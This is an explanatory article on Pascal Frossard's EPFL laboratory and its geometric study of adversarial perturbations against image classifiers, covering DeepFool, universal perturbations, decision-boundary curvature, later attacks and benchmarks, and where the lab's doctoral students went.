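# Pascal Frossard's LTS4 laboratory and the geometry of adversarial robustness

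## The laboratory, its students and the problem they studied

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "whale" or "school bus". The most accurate classifiers of the 2010s were deep neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. These networks can label ordinary photographs well and still switch to a wrong label when somebody changes the pixels by an amount too small to see. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), in which a network labelled a barely altered picture of a school bus "ostrich".

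From 2015 on, Pascal Frossard's Signal Processing Laboratory 4 (LTS4) at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, studied adversarial robustness as a problem of geometry. His students first asked how far a picture lies from the surface where the network's answer changes. They then asked how that surface bends, and later which patterns in the data determine its position.

Random changes of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely change a network's label. In *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google in Zurich, Frossard (2017) showed a photograph of a cauliflower that a network relabelled as an artichoke. Random noise had to be visible to switch the label, but the adversarial perturbation switched it invisibly. Changing the label therefore takes a much larger disturbance in most directions than in a few.

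### Robustness as a distance

"Direction" is meant literally here. A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for each colour value at each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, one or more for each category, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. A picture's margin is its distance from that surface.

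Measuring distance requires a rule for the length of a perturbation, and the laboratory mostly used the l2 norm. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value, which extends ordinary straight-line length to many dimensions. A perturbation can have a small l2 norm because it changes few pixels or because it changes all of them very slightly.

With that rule in hand, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined the robustness of a classifier at a picture x as the length of the smallest perturbation r that changes its answer k:

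Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

This is just the margin under another name. To get one number for a whole classifier, they divided the length by the norm of the picture itself and averaged over the data:

ρ = average over x of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂

The division makes ρ relative, so large pixel values alone do not make an image count as more robust.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.2 for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, so the perturbation was on average a fifth as long as the picture. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, the estimate was 0.0019. A perturbation of that relative length, spread evenly over a photograph, would change each colour value by about 0.2% of the photograph's typical value. Both figures are upper limits on the true ρ because they come from DeepFool, the algorithm that gave the paper its name, which finds a short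 perturbation but not necessarily the shortest.

The definition compares the network's prediction before and after the change, without using the correct label. A classifier that gave every image the same label would therefore have no decision boundary and unlimited robustness, but it would be useless. A useful classifier has to change its prediction somewhere, so a large margin is only worth having alongside accuracy.

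Researchers usually test a defence with a different measure of robustness. They fix a budget, meaning a maximum size of perturbation, and count the network's errors when an attacker may use any perturbation within it. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this practice and criticise it for underestimating attackers who change or combine their methods. The exact margin of every picture would be enough to work out the result for any budget in the same norm, because the pictures that survive are those that the network labels correctly and whose margin exceeds the budget. A test at a single budget gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against budget. Amerehi and Healy, writing a decade after DeepFool, still treat the fragility of image classifiers as a well-known failure.

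Nobody can search 150,528 dimensions by trial and error, so nearly all the methods in this field rely on the gradient. The gradient of a score at a given picture lists how fast the score rises as each colour value rises. Together, these rates give the direction in which the score rises fastest, and calculating them for a neural network takes little computing time. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's internal weights. The training program adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are.

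Adversarial training alters the training pictures to fool the network, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on the altered pictures. Researchers hope this pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

### A signal processing laboratory

Frossard worked on other subjects before adversarial robustness. He joined EPFL in April 2003 from IBM's Watson research centre in New York State and has headed LTS4 ever since, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures*. His 2017 slides list the laboratory's main topics as image and video processing and graph signal processing, which extends the mathematics of signals to measurements taken across a network, such as traffic on roads or activity in a brain. Robustness was one line of work among several. EPFL's page *Pascal Frossard* lists 35 people whose theses he directed, including the four who matter most here.

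The background shows in the work, although Frossard does not draw the connection himself. In his talk, he sorts perturbations into kinds of "noise" and asks how much of each a classifier can withstand. One kind is adversarial. Another, which he calls semi-random, is the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen set of directions, and it falls between adversarial and purely random noise. The last, universal noise, is a single perturbation that changes the network's answer on most pictures. To show its effect, he drew a graph with the labels as nodes and an arrow from each label to the one that most of its pictures switched to. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published their overview of the field, *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (2017), in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* with the subtitle "A geometrical perspective".

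The talk is also the plainest public record of Frossard's views on the reliability of these systems. Under the heading "Are we done?" he wrote that deep learning was popular and very successful but did not equal deep understanding. Designing a network well, he wrote, was "often an art". A later slide is titled "Classifiers are really not robust!" He thought this mattered because attackers could produce universal perturbations fairly easily, and because the perturbations might help researchers understand the geometry of the networks. His list of future work included the fundamental limits on robustness and new architectures that would improve it. He also asked whether the field should go back to ideas from human vision.

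### The students

Alhussein Fawzi was the first of the four to finish. His early work covered more than adversarial perturbations. In 2015 he and Frossard published *Manitest*, a paper on whether classifiers are really invariant, and another followed in 2016 on nuisance variables, the features of a picture that should not affect its label. They also worked out theoretical limits on the adversarial robustness of some simpler families of classifier with Omar Fawzi of the École normale supérieure in Lyon. Alhussein Fawzi's thesis, *Robust image classification* (2016), covers random noise, geometric transformations, occlusions and changes of lighting.

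Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli started his doctorate in 2014, straight after a master's degree at EPFL, and worked with Fawzi from the beginning. They wrote DeepFool and a 2016 paper on random and semi-random noise with Frossard. They then shared first authorship of *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), again with Omar Fawzi and Frossard. By January 2017 Frossard's slides listed Alhussein Fawzi's affiliation as both EPFL and the University of California, Los Angeles, so part of the collaboration seems to have been remote.

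The universal perturbations brought the laboratory some public attention. In an interview EPFL published in March 2017, *When deep learning mistakes a coffee maker for a cobra*, Fawzi called deep-learning systems black boxes and asked whether people should trust them blindly. Moosavi-Dezfooli found it alarming that one nearly invisible perturbation could make a network fail on almost all images. He worried about medical imaging, which needs systems with guaranteed results, and about people with bad intentions, who could presumably find such perturbations too, since this one had been "fairly easy to find". As an explanation, he said that a two-year-old who has seen five pictures of cats has the concept of a cat, whereas a network has no concept and sorts through a series of clues. He made this remark without an experiment to support it, but the laboratory later investigated a related question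 with measurements in its work on features.

Moosavi-Dezfooli presented his thesis in November 2019. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* begins with algorithms for finding perturbations, moves on to the shape of the decision boundary, and ends with applications to detecting perturbed images and training more robust networks. In the acknowledgements, he writes that he is "not sure how much of this thesis would exist" without Fawzi's encouragement. He also thanks two younger labmates, Apostolos and Guillermo.

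With Apostolos Modas and Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, the emphasis moved from the boundary to the data. *DeepFool* had already noted in its introduction that adversarial perturbations help to show which features a classifier uses, but it did not pursue the point. Modas came to the idea through sparse perturbations, which alter only a few pixels. He noticed that the vulnerable pixels tended to coincide with meaningful parts of the picture, which suggested to him that adversarial examples are deeply connected to the features a network learns. His thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), examines this connection and then ordinary image corruptions, which no adversary has designed.

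Ortiz-Jiménez arrived in November 2018 with a master's degree from Delft. He worked closely with Modas, and the two were equal first authors of two papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. One of the papers was about how discriminative features (patterns that help to tell the classes apart) influence a network's decision boundary. Frossard and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who had left Lausanne by then, were co-authors of both. In 2021 the four wrote a review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, which treats adversarial robustness as a tool for understanding and improving deep learning.

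The European research network ELLIS supported part of Ortiz-Jiménez's doctorate, and its page *Guillermo Ortiz Jiménez* gives his project's title as "A geometric look to understand generalization and robustness of deep learning". Through ELLIS he spent the first half of 2022 at Oxford with Philip Torr, whose group worked on the robustness of neural networks. In 2023 he published a paper with Torr and others on the sudden collapse of robustness that can happen during fast adversarial training. His interests had shifted by the end of his doctorate, and his last paper from LTS4, written with Alessandro Favero, another of Frossard's doctoral students, is about editing large pre-trained models. His CV dates the doctorate to October 2023, but his homepage places the defence in December.

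### Where they went

Fawzi moved furthest from the subject. At Google DeepMind he led the team that built AlphaTensor in 2022, according to Kahn (2025) in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*. AlphaTensor was an AI system that discovered new procedures for matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third and takes up much of the computing time in neural networks. Different sequences of multiplications and additions can produce the same result, and some are shorter than others.

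A year later Fawzi and the team developed FunSearch, in which a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic evaluator discards the ones that fail. He also worked on the early stages of AlphaEvolve, which uses several language models to write whole programs. Google says AlphaEvolve sped up matrix multiplication in its Gemini models by 23 percent.

In September 2025 Fawzi was chief executive of Hiverge, a six-employee company in Cambridge, England, that had just announced its launch with $5 million in funding. He had founded it with Bernardino Romera-Paredes, also from DeepMind, and his brother Hamza Fawzi, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge. Kahn describes its product as a platform that generates and tests new algorithms for business tasks such as delivery routing and product recommendations.

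Moosavi-Dezfooli continued to work on robustness. According to Imperial College London's undated page *Dr Seyed Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli*, he was a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich from 2019 to 2021 and then became a lecturer in electrical engineering in London. More recently he has been at Apple, where he had been an intern as a student. He gives an Apple address in *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), which he wrote with Mahdi Salmani and with Alireza Abdollahpoorrostam of EPFL. The paper deals with attackers who can only send pictures to a classifier and observe its answers, and for whom some queries cost more than others. Salmani and colleagues report lower total costs and smaller perturbations than existing attacks, by up to 40 percent in some settings.

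Ortiz-Jiménez joined Google DeepMind in London as a research scientist in January 2024. His homepage, which lists no later news, describes the job as making AI "more reliable and trustworthy".

Frossard stayed in Lausanne and took on a more public role. In November 2023 EPFL announced a new AI Center with him and the epidemiologist Marcel Salathé as co-directors. In Rochat's announcement, *Opening of the new EPFL AI Center* (2023), Frossard said that AI reaches so far into science, education and the rest of life that people could use it "responsibly and productively" only through a highly collaborative approach. He spoke much more generally there than in his 2017 slides and did not mention robustness.

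## Distance to the decision boundary and the DeepFool algorithm

Before the Lausanne laboratory offered its own explanation of adversarial perturbations, researchers had proposed two that nearly contradicted each other. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described the effect, suspected that the high complexity of neural networks caused it. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy himself then argued that the networks were too linear.

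A linear classifier multiplies each colour value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of 150,528 values by an invisible amount and picks the sign of each change to suit its weight, the tiny effects all push the total the same way and can add up to a large change. Goodfellow and his co-authors based the fast gradient sign method on this idea. In a single step, the attack moves every colour value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.

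### Classifiers too inflexible for their task

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attributed adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. Loosely speaking, a family of classifiers is flexible if it can produce boundaries of many shapes. Linear classifiers can produce only flat boundaries, while quadratic classifiers, which also multiply pairs of colour values together, can produce curved ones. This view is closer to Goodfellow's than to Szegedy's, since linear classifiers are the least flexible. Fawzi and colleagues also proved limits on robustness that hold for every classifier in a family, however it is trained, but only for the linear and quadratic families, not for neural networks.

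They illustrated the idea with small square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A linear classifier cannot detect the direction of the line, but it can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the brightness of the pixels. Its margin is then only √d · a, where d is the number of pixels, or 0.1 for four-pixel images with a = 0.05. A quadratic classifier can compare pixels and detect the direction of the line, which gives it a margin of about 0.71 whatever the value of a. Neither classifier makes any errors, so accuracy alone would not reveal the difference in margin.

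The general result depends on what Fawzi and colleagues call distinguishability, a measure of how different the two classes look to a given family of classifiers. For linear classifiers, it is the distance between the average picture of one class, μ₁, and the average picture of the other, μ₂. If the classes are equally common and the boundary passes through the origin, then

ρ ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ + 2MR

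Here ρ is the average margin, without the division by the picture's length used in the DeepFool paper. R is the error rate, and M is an upper limit on the length of any picture.

The first term is easy to derive for a classifier without errors. The margin of a picture x is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂, where w is the weight vector. Its average over both classes is half the distance between the class means μ₁ and μ₂ along w. The distance along one direction cannot exceed the full distance, so no choice of weights can make the average margin larger than half the full distance between the means. Photographs of one kind of object vary so much that the means of two classes can lie very close together, and then every accurate linear classifier is fragile.

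For quadratic classifiers, distinguishability compares averages of products of pixel values instead. Fawzi and colleagues collect these averages for each class in a matrix, C₁ or C₂. For a classifier without errors and equally common classes, their limit is

ρ ≤ 2√(½K‖C₁ − C₂‖∗)

The double bars with a star denote the nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. K restricts how strongly the classifier may favour one class. Two classes can have the same average image and still differ in these products, so the quadratic limit is often much higher.

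They tested the theory on two tasks: telling handwritten fours from fives, and aeroplanes from cars. They scaled every picture to length 1. The limits below leave out the error terms.

| Task | Classifier | Limit | Measured margin | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours and fives | Linear | 0.14 | 0.08 | 7.0% |
| Fours and fives | Quadratic | 1.4 | 0.19 | 1.0% |
| Aeroplanes and cars | Linear | 0.06 | 0.04 | 21.3% |
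| Aeroplanes and cars | Quadratic | 0.87 | 0.03 | 15.3% |

The theory fits the results for digits well, but not nearly as well those for photographs, where the quadratic classifier was more accurate than the linear one but no more robust. Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that the limit of 0.87 leaves plenty of room for a better training method to improve robustness. They may be right, but an upper limit so far above the measured value cannot explain why this classifier was fragile.

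They also compared neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers, stopping training when each misclassified about 35% of pictures. Robustness rose clearly from one layer to two but hardly at all from two to three. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, both had a margin of about 0.3% of the picture's length. These networks are very flexible, so inflexibility can be the main cause only if classifying photographs requires far more flexibility than they have.

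### Why random noise does so little

The linear theory explains random noise more convincingly. Near a flat boundary, only the component of a perturbation that points straight at the boundary matters. An adversarial perturbation points entirely in that direction. Random noise spreads its length over d mutually perpendicular directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem its typical component in any one of them is 1/√d of its total length. It therefore has to be roughly √d times longer to have the same effect. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

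The exact ratio depends on how often random noise is allowed to change the label. Fawzi and colleagues define robustness to noise as the greatest length at which at most a chosen fraction of random perturbations change the label. With that fraction set at 1%, their theorem puts the ratio for such a picture between about 119 and 414. Their linear digit classifier withstood random noise of length 0.97, about twelve times its adversarial margin and almost as long as the picture itself. The quadratic classifier showed a similar gap, although the theorem does not cover that classifier.

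### How DeepFool works

Fawzi and colleagues measured the margins of their neural networks using DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2016. The algorithm builds on the one case with an exact solution, a linear classifier with two classes.

Such a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of f. The boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and the shortest way there is the perpendicular, which runs along w. The minimal perturbation is therefore

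r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Take f = 3x + 4y − 5 at the point (3, 4). There f equals 20, w is (3, 4) and its squared length is 25. The perturbation is −20/25 times (3, 4), or (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. It leads to (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero.

A network's boundary bends, so the formula no longer gives the answer in one step. DeepFool replaces f near the current point with its tangent plane, a step called linearisation, and moves to the nearest place where the plane reaches zero. It then computes a new tangent plane at that place and repeats the step:

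rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

The gradient ∇f replaces the weights w. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is Newton's method, a classic procedure for finding where a function is zero, applied to a function of many variables.

Suppose the decision boundary is the unit circle, where f = x² + y² − 1 equals zero, and DeepFool starts at (2, 0). There f is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the first step has length 3/4 and leads to x = 1.25. The next two steps lead to 1.025 and about 1.0003. In exact arithmetic, the steps would never reach the boundary at x = 1, because f curves upwards and each tangent plane reaches zero before f does. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. After the third step, this moves the point to about 0.98, inside the circle, and the label changes.

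With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between the current label and each other class. It does this by dividing the absolute difference between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. The algorithm steps towards the nearest boundary, then estimates all the distances again from the new point. The nearest boundary may not be with the class that has the second-highest score, because a class with a lower score can be closer if its score rises faster relative to the current label's.

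The same derivation works for other norms. Under the l∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any colour value, the best step changes every value by the same amount. This resembles a step of the fast gradient sign method, except that DeepFool calculates the step size from the scores instead of requiring someone to choose it.

### The experiments of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with Szegedy and colleagues' slower method, which solves a series of optimisation problems for every picture. The comparison used Network in Network (NIN) to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and GoogLeNet to classify the larger ones in ImageNet. The sizes below are average perturbation lengths relative to the length of the picture.

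| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet | 0.0019 in 0.8 s | 0.047 in 0.08 s | No figure |

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage. That method needs a fixed step size, and the experimenters chose the smallest one that fooled the network on 90% of the pictures, so easily fooled pictures were changed more than necessary. It also spreads its changes evenly, which is inefficient in the l2 norm. In the l∞ norm, DeepFool's advantage on NIN narrowed from about fivefold to threefold. DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly smaller than those from Szegedy's method, and the main gain was speed. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, which made it practical to measure margins on thousands of large photographs.

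Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues at the laboratory also tried to make trained networks more robust by giving them five more passes over the training data, using only perturbed pictures. With DeepFool's pictures, the margins of the digit networks grew by 50% and NIN's by about 40%. NIN's test error fell from 11.5% to 11.2%. With pictures from the fast gradient sign method, it rose to 21.2%, and margins sometimes shrank. For LeNet, a smaller network, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.6% to 20.0% with DeepFool but rose to 28.6% with the fast gradient sign method.

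Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard suspected that the fast gradient sign method changed images too much. To check, they trained networks with DeepFool perturbations enlarged to two and three times their original length, and these networks were indeed less robust. Some enlarged perturbations made a handwritten "1" look like a "7" while it was still labeled "1", so the network was learning from a wrong label.

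The weakness of this experiment is that DeepFool both produced the training images and measured the improvement. In another test, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the benefit of training on its own perturbations and failed to detect an early loss of robustness. They concluded that an inaccurate attack can mislead researchers about a network's robustness. This also applies to DeepFool once a more accurate attack exists.

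### A greedy method and its successors

According to the original paper, DeepFool can miss the shortest perturbation because it is greedy. Each step moves from the current point to the nearest approximate boundary, but the algorithm doesn't check whether the steps add up to the shortest perturbation of the original image.

Seven years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli returned to the question in *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023). *SuperDeepFool* started from two properties that every minimal perturbation to a smooth boundary must have. It ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations had neither property. On ResNet-18, a common modern network, many still changed the label after being shortened by several percent, so they had gone well past the boundary.

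DeepFool did worse on angles. Ideally, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the decision boundary would be 1. DeepFool's was 0.89 on the small LeNet but 0.14 on ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees, which means its perturbations on ResNet-18 were almost parallel to the boundary.

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, then corrects the perturbation by keeping only the part that lies along the perpendicular to the boundary at the point reached. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the algorithm runs DeepFool again from there. On a Wide ResNet classifying CIFAR-10, this cut the median perturbation from 0.26 to 0.09 and raised the number of gradient calculations from 14 to 25. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.09. DeepFool had therefore overstated the typical margin of these networks about threefold.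 Its 2016 figures for the smallest networks are probably more accurate, since the angle was much better on LeNet.

Other researchers had already found shorter perturbations with other methods. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack adds the perturbation's length to a measure of how far the network scores the original label above the others, then lowers the total in many small gradient steps. The FAB attack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, keeps DeepFool's linearisation but also pulls each new point back towards the original picture. In the comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on the Wide ResNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a median perturbation length of 0.12 after 90,000 gradient calculations, and FAB reached 0.11 after 100.

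SuperDeepFool did not always find the smallest perturbation. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, the ALMA attack found a median perturbation of 1.26, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool, but it needed 1,000 gradient calculations instead of 52. The original DeepFool's median was 5.31, and it failed on 6.6% of the images. DeepFool's errors can evidently be much larger on networks with defenses.

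### A standard baseline and a different test

Researchers nevertheless came to routinely compare new attacks with DeepFool. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists it in an early software collection of attacks and warns that users cannot choose which wrong label it produces. The surveys *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) each gave it its own entry. Others extended it. *SmoothFool* (2020), for example, adapts the method to find smooth perturbations. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the DeepFool paper as the eleventh most influential from CVPR 2016, based on citations in research papers and patents as of March 2026.

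Tests of defences, meanwhile, settled on fixed budgets. Instead of looking for the shortest r that changes the label, an attack with a budget ε tries to solve

maximise the loss at x + r such that ‖r‖ ≤ ε

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) regard finding a minimal perturbation as harder than attacking with a fixed budget, because the attack must shorten the perturbation as well as cause a wrong label. A fixed-budget attack only has to cause a wrong label while staying within the limit. In both cases, a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

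By 2020, the field's main problem was that published results were unreliable. Researchers tested their own defences with attacks and settings of their choice, and stronger attacks often broke those defences later. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published that year, offered a common test that needs no tuning. It combines three attacks that use the network's gradients with one that uses only its outputs, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. For almost all the published defences tested, AutoAttack found less robustness than the original papers had reported. One of the four attacks in this standard test is FAB, a descendant of DeepFool.

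RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to every entry at the same perturbation sizes. Common choices for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 of the full colour range in the l∞ norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. The leaderboard grew to more than 120 models and helped make accuracy at a fixed perturbation size the usual measure of robustness. These results are easy to compare, and anyone can confirm that a perturbed image is within the size limit and receives the wrong label. Confirming that a perturbation is the shortest one possible is far harder.

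Minimal perturbations can still be useful in a fixed-budget test. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's most computationally demanding component with SuperDeepFool and shortened any perturbation that exceeded the budget. On one robust network, the number of gradient calculations fell from about 1,240 to 432 per picture, and measured accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.2%, so the new test was also slightly stricter. On another, measured accuracy was 0.8 points higher, so the new combination missed some perturbations that the original had found.

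AttackBench scores both kinds of attack on the same scale. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest budget that worked. An attack scores 100% if, on every image, its perturbation is as short as the shortest one any attack found.

DeepFool ranked among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 in both the l2 and l∞ norms. Its better l2 implementation averaged 40.6% over five networks, while DDN, an attack that adjusts the direction and length of a perturbation separately, scored 92.9%. DeepFool's score varied widely between networks, with 67.2% on the undefended network and 0.9% on one whose defence works by making gradients uninformative. On the undefended network, it used only about 160 of its 2,000 passes and finished in 21 seconds,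 compared with 262 for DDN, so it remains a reasonable choice there for a quick, rough estimate.

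## Curvature of the decision boundary and of the loss

DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat at each step and corrects the resulting error at the next, so it works fastest where the boundary hardly bends. The laboratory began studying this bending directly in 2016. In its papers, "curvature" can refer to the curvature of the decision boundary or that of the loss.

Boundary curvature measures how sharply the surface between two classes bends. A plane that cuts through this surface leaves a curve, and the curvature at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. The surface can bend strongly in one direction and not at all in another. Loss curvature measures how fast the gradient of the training loss changes as the input picture changes. One can be zero when the other is not. For example, a linear classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss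 has a flat boundary, but its loss is curved because it stays near zero deep inside the correct class and climbs steadily on the wrong side.

### Perturbations within a random subspace

In their 2016 paper on random and semi-random noise, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard asked how much of a perturbation has to be adversarial. They picked m random directions out of the d available and looked for the shortest perturbation, r_S, that used only those directions. Setting m to 1 gives random noise, and setting it to d gives the ordinary minimal perturbation r. If the boundary is nearly flat, then

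‖r_S‖₂ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r‖₂

With m = 1, this reduces to the √d rule for random noise. Projecting the perpendicular to the boundary onto a random m-dimensional subspace typically leaves a fraction √(m/d) of its length, so a perturbation confined to that subspace has to be √(d/m) times as long. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a photograph.

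"Nearly flat" has a precise meaning here. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the point without crossing the boundary, on whichever side has less room. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary. Once m is in the hundreds, the theorem requires roughly

κ‖r‖₂ ≤ 0.2 · m/d

for every class whose boundary is close enough to matter. With m at 1% of d, the smallest ball must have a radius about 500 times the margin.

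The measured length closely matched the prediction, averaging 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length across four combinations of network and dataset, with m between d/100 and d/4. In one demonstration, the perturbation consisted of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and the network labelled the perturbed image a pineapple.

The evidence for the curvature condition itself is weaker. Fawzi and his co-authors could not measure κ in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked almost flat except where the boundaries of two classes met. Each slice contained one random direction, which would usually miss the few strongly curved directions that the laboratory soon found.

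### One perturbation for most pictures

To build a universal perturbation v, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from zero and went through a set of images one at a time. Whenever v did not change an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the shortest addition that would, and added it to v. If v then exceeded a size limit, they replaced it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. They repeated passes through the set until v changed the labels of a chosen share of the images.

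They used 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per class, and tested the result on 50,000 others. The limit was 2,000 in the l2 norm, about 4% of the l2 norm of an average picture, and 10 in the l∞ norm, on a colour scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of test pictures whose label changed. The last column shows the results of applying each l∞ perturbation to the other five networks.

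| Network | l2 | l∞ | l∞, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

A universal perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than the number of classes, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. Five extra passes of training lowered the share of labels changed for VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%, but after a second round the share was 80.0%.

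If the boundary's orientations near different pictures were unrelated, a universal perturbation would need to be about as long as random noise, roughly 20,000 instead of 2,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore collected the perpendiculars to the boundary near many pictures and found that most lay close to a subspace with few dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace changed 38% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector. The subspace was clearly part of the explanation, but the algorithm's perturbation changed about 85% of the labels at the same length.

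In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues attributed the rest to curvature. If a picture is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, a sideways move, parallel to the boundary, never crosses it. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 5 with the picture inside, still at distance 1 from the edge, a sideways move of length 3 reaches it. When the boundary curves towards many pictures along the same direction, one perturbation in that direction can push them all across. Their theorem guarantees a universal perturbation when the boundary curves this way along most directions in some shared subspace, and the length needed shrinks as the curvature grows.

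They tested this on LeNet with CIFAR-10. From 100 images, they computed the directions in which the boundary curved most strongly towards the data on average. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed nearly 85% of labels at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs. The original algorithm did about as well but required at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars did worse. The high-curvature subspace contains many very different perturbations, which would explain why training against ten of them gave so little protection. It also partly overlapped with another network's corresponding subspace, as one would expect if universal perturbations transfer.

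### The shape of the classification regions

The same group also studied whether a class occupies one connected region or many scattered pieces. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of their 2018 CVPR paper on the topology and geometry of deep networks, describes an algorithm that looks for a path between two images with the same label that stays within that class. The algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the region, it moves the midpoint back inside and tries again on each half. It found a path for all 1,000 pairs in each of three tests on CaffeNet, even when one endpoint was random noise perturbed to receive the right label. This does not prove that every region is connected, but scattered pieces would probably have produced some failures. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions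 in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines the stronger property that any closed loop within a region can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

Near the images, the decision boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and different images shared these curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues selected the 200 most curved shared directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space. The component of a random perturbation in these directions had about 0.25 of the perturbation's full length, as √(200/3072) predicts. For adversarial perturbations, the figure was 0.64 on LeNet and 0.60 on Network in Network, so even a perturbation made for a single image has a large component in these directions.

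Averaged over all directions, the decision boundary curved slightly away from natural pictures. A minimally perturbed picture lies just across the boundary, so the average curvature measured from there has the opposite sign. (The preprint's table reverses the signs given in its text, but the contrast is the same.) Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that needs no training on perturbed pictures. At its best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. Its accuracy fell as they made the perturbations larger, so an attacker could weaken it by pushing pictures further past the boundary.

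All these measurements share a technical problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) points out that the curvature of such a boundary is strictly zero or undefined everywhere. The useful quantity is how much the boundary bends over a short distance, and its value depends on the distance chosen.

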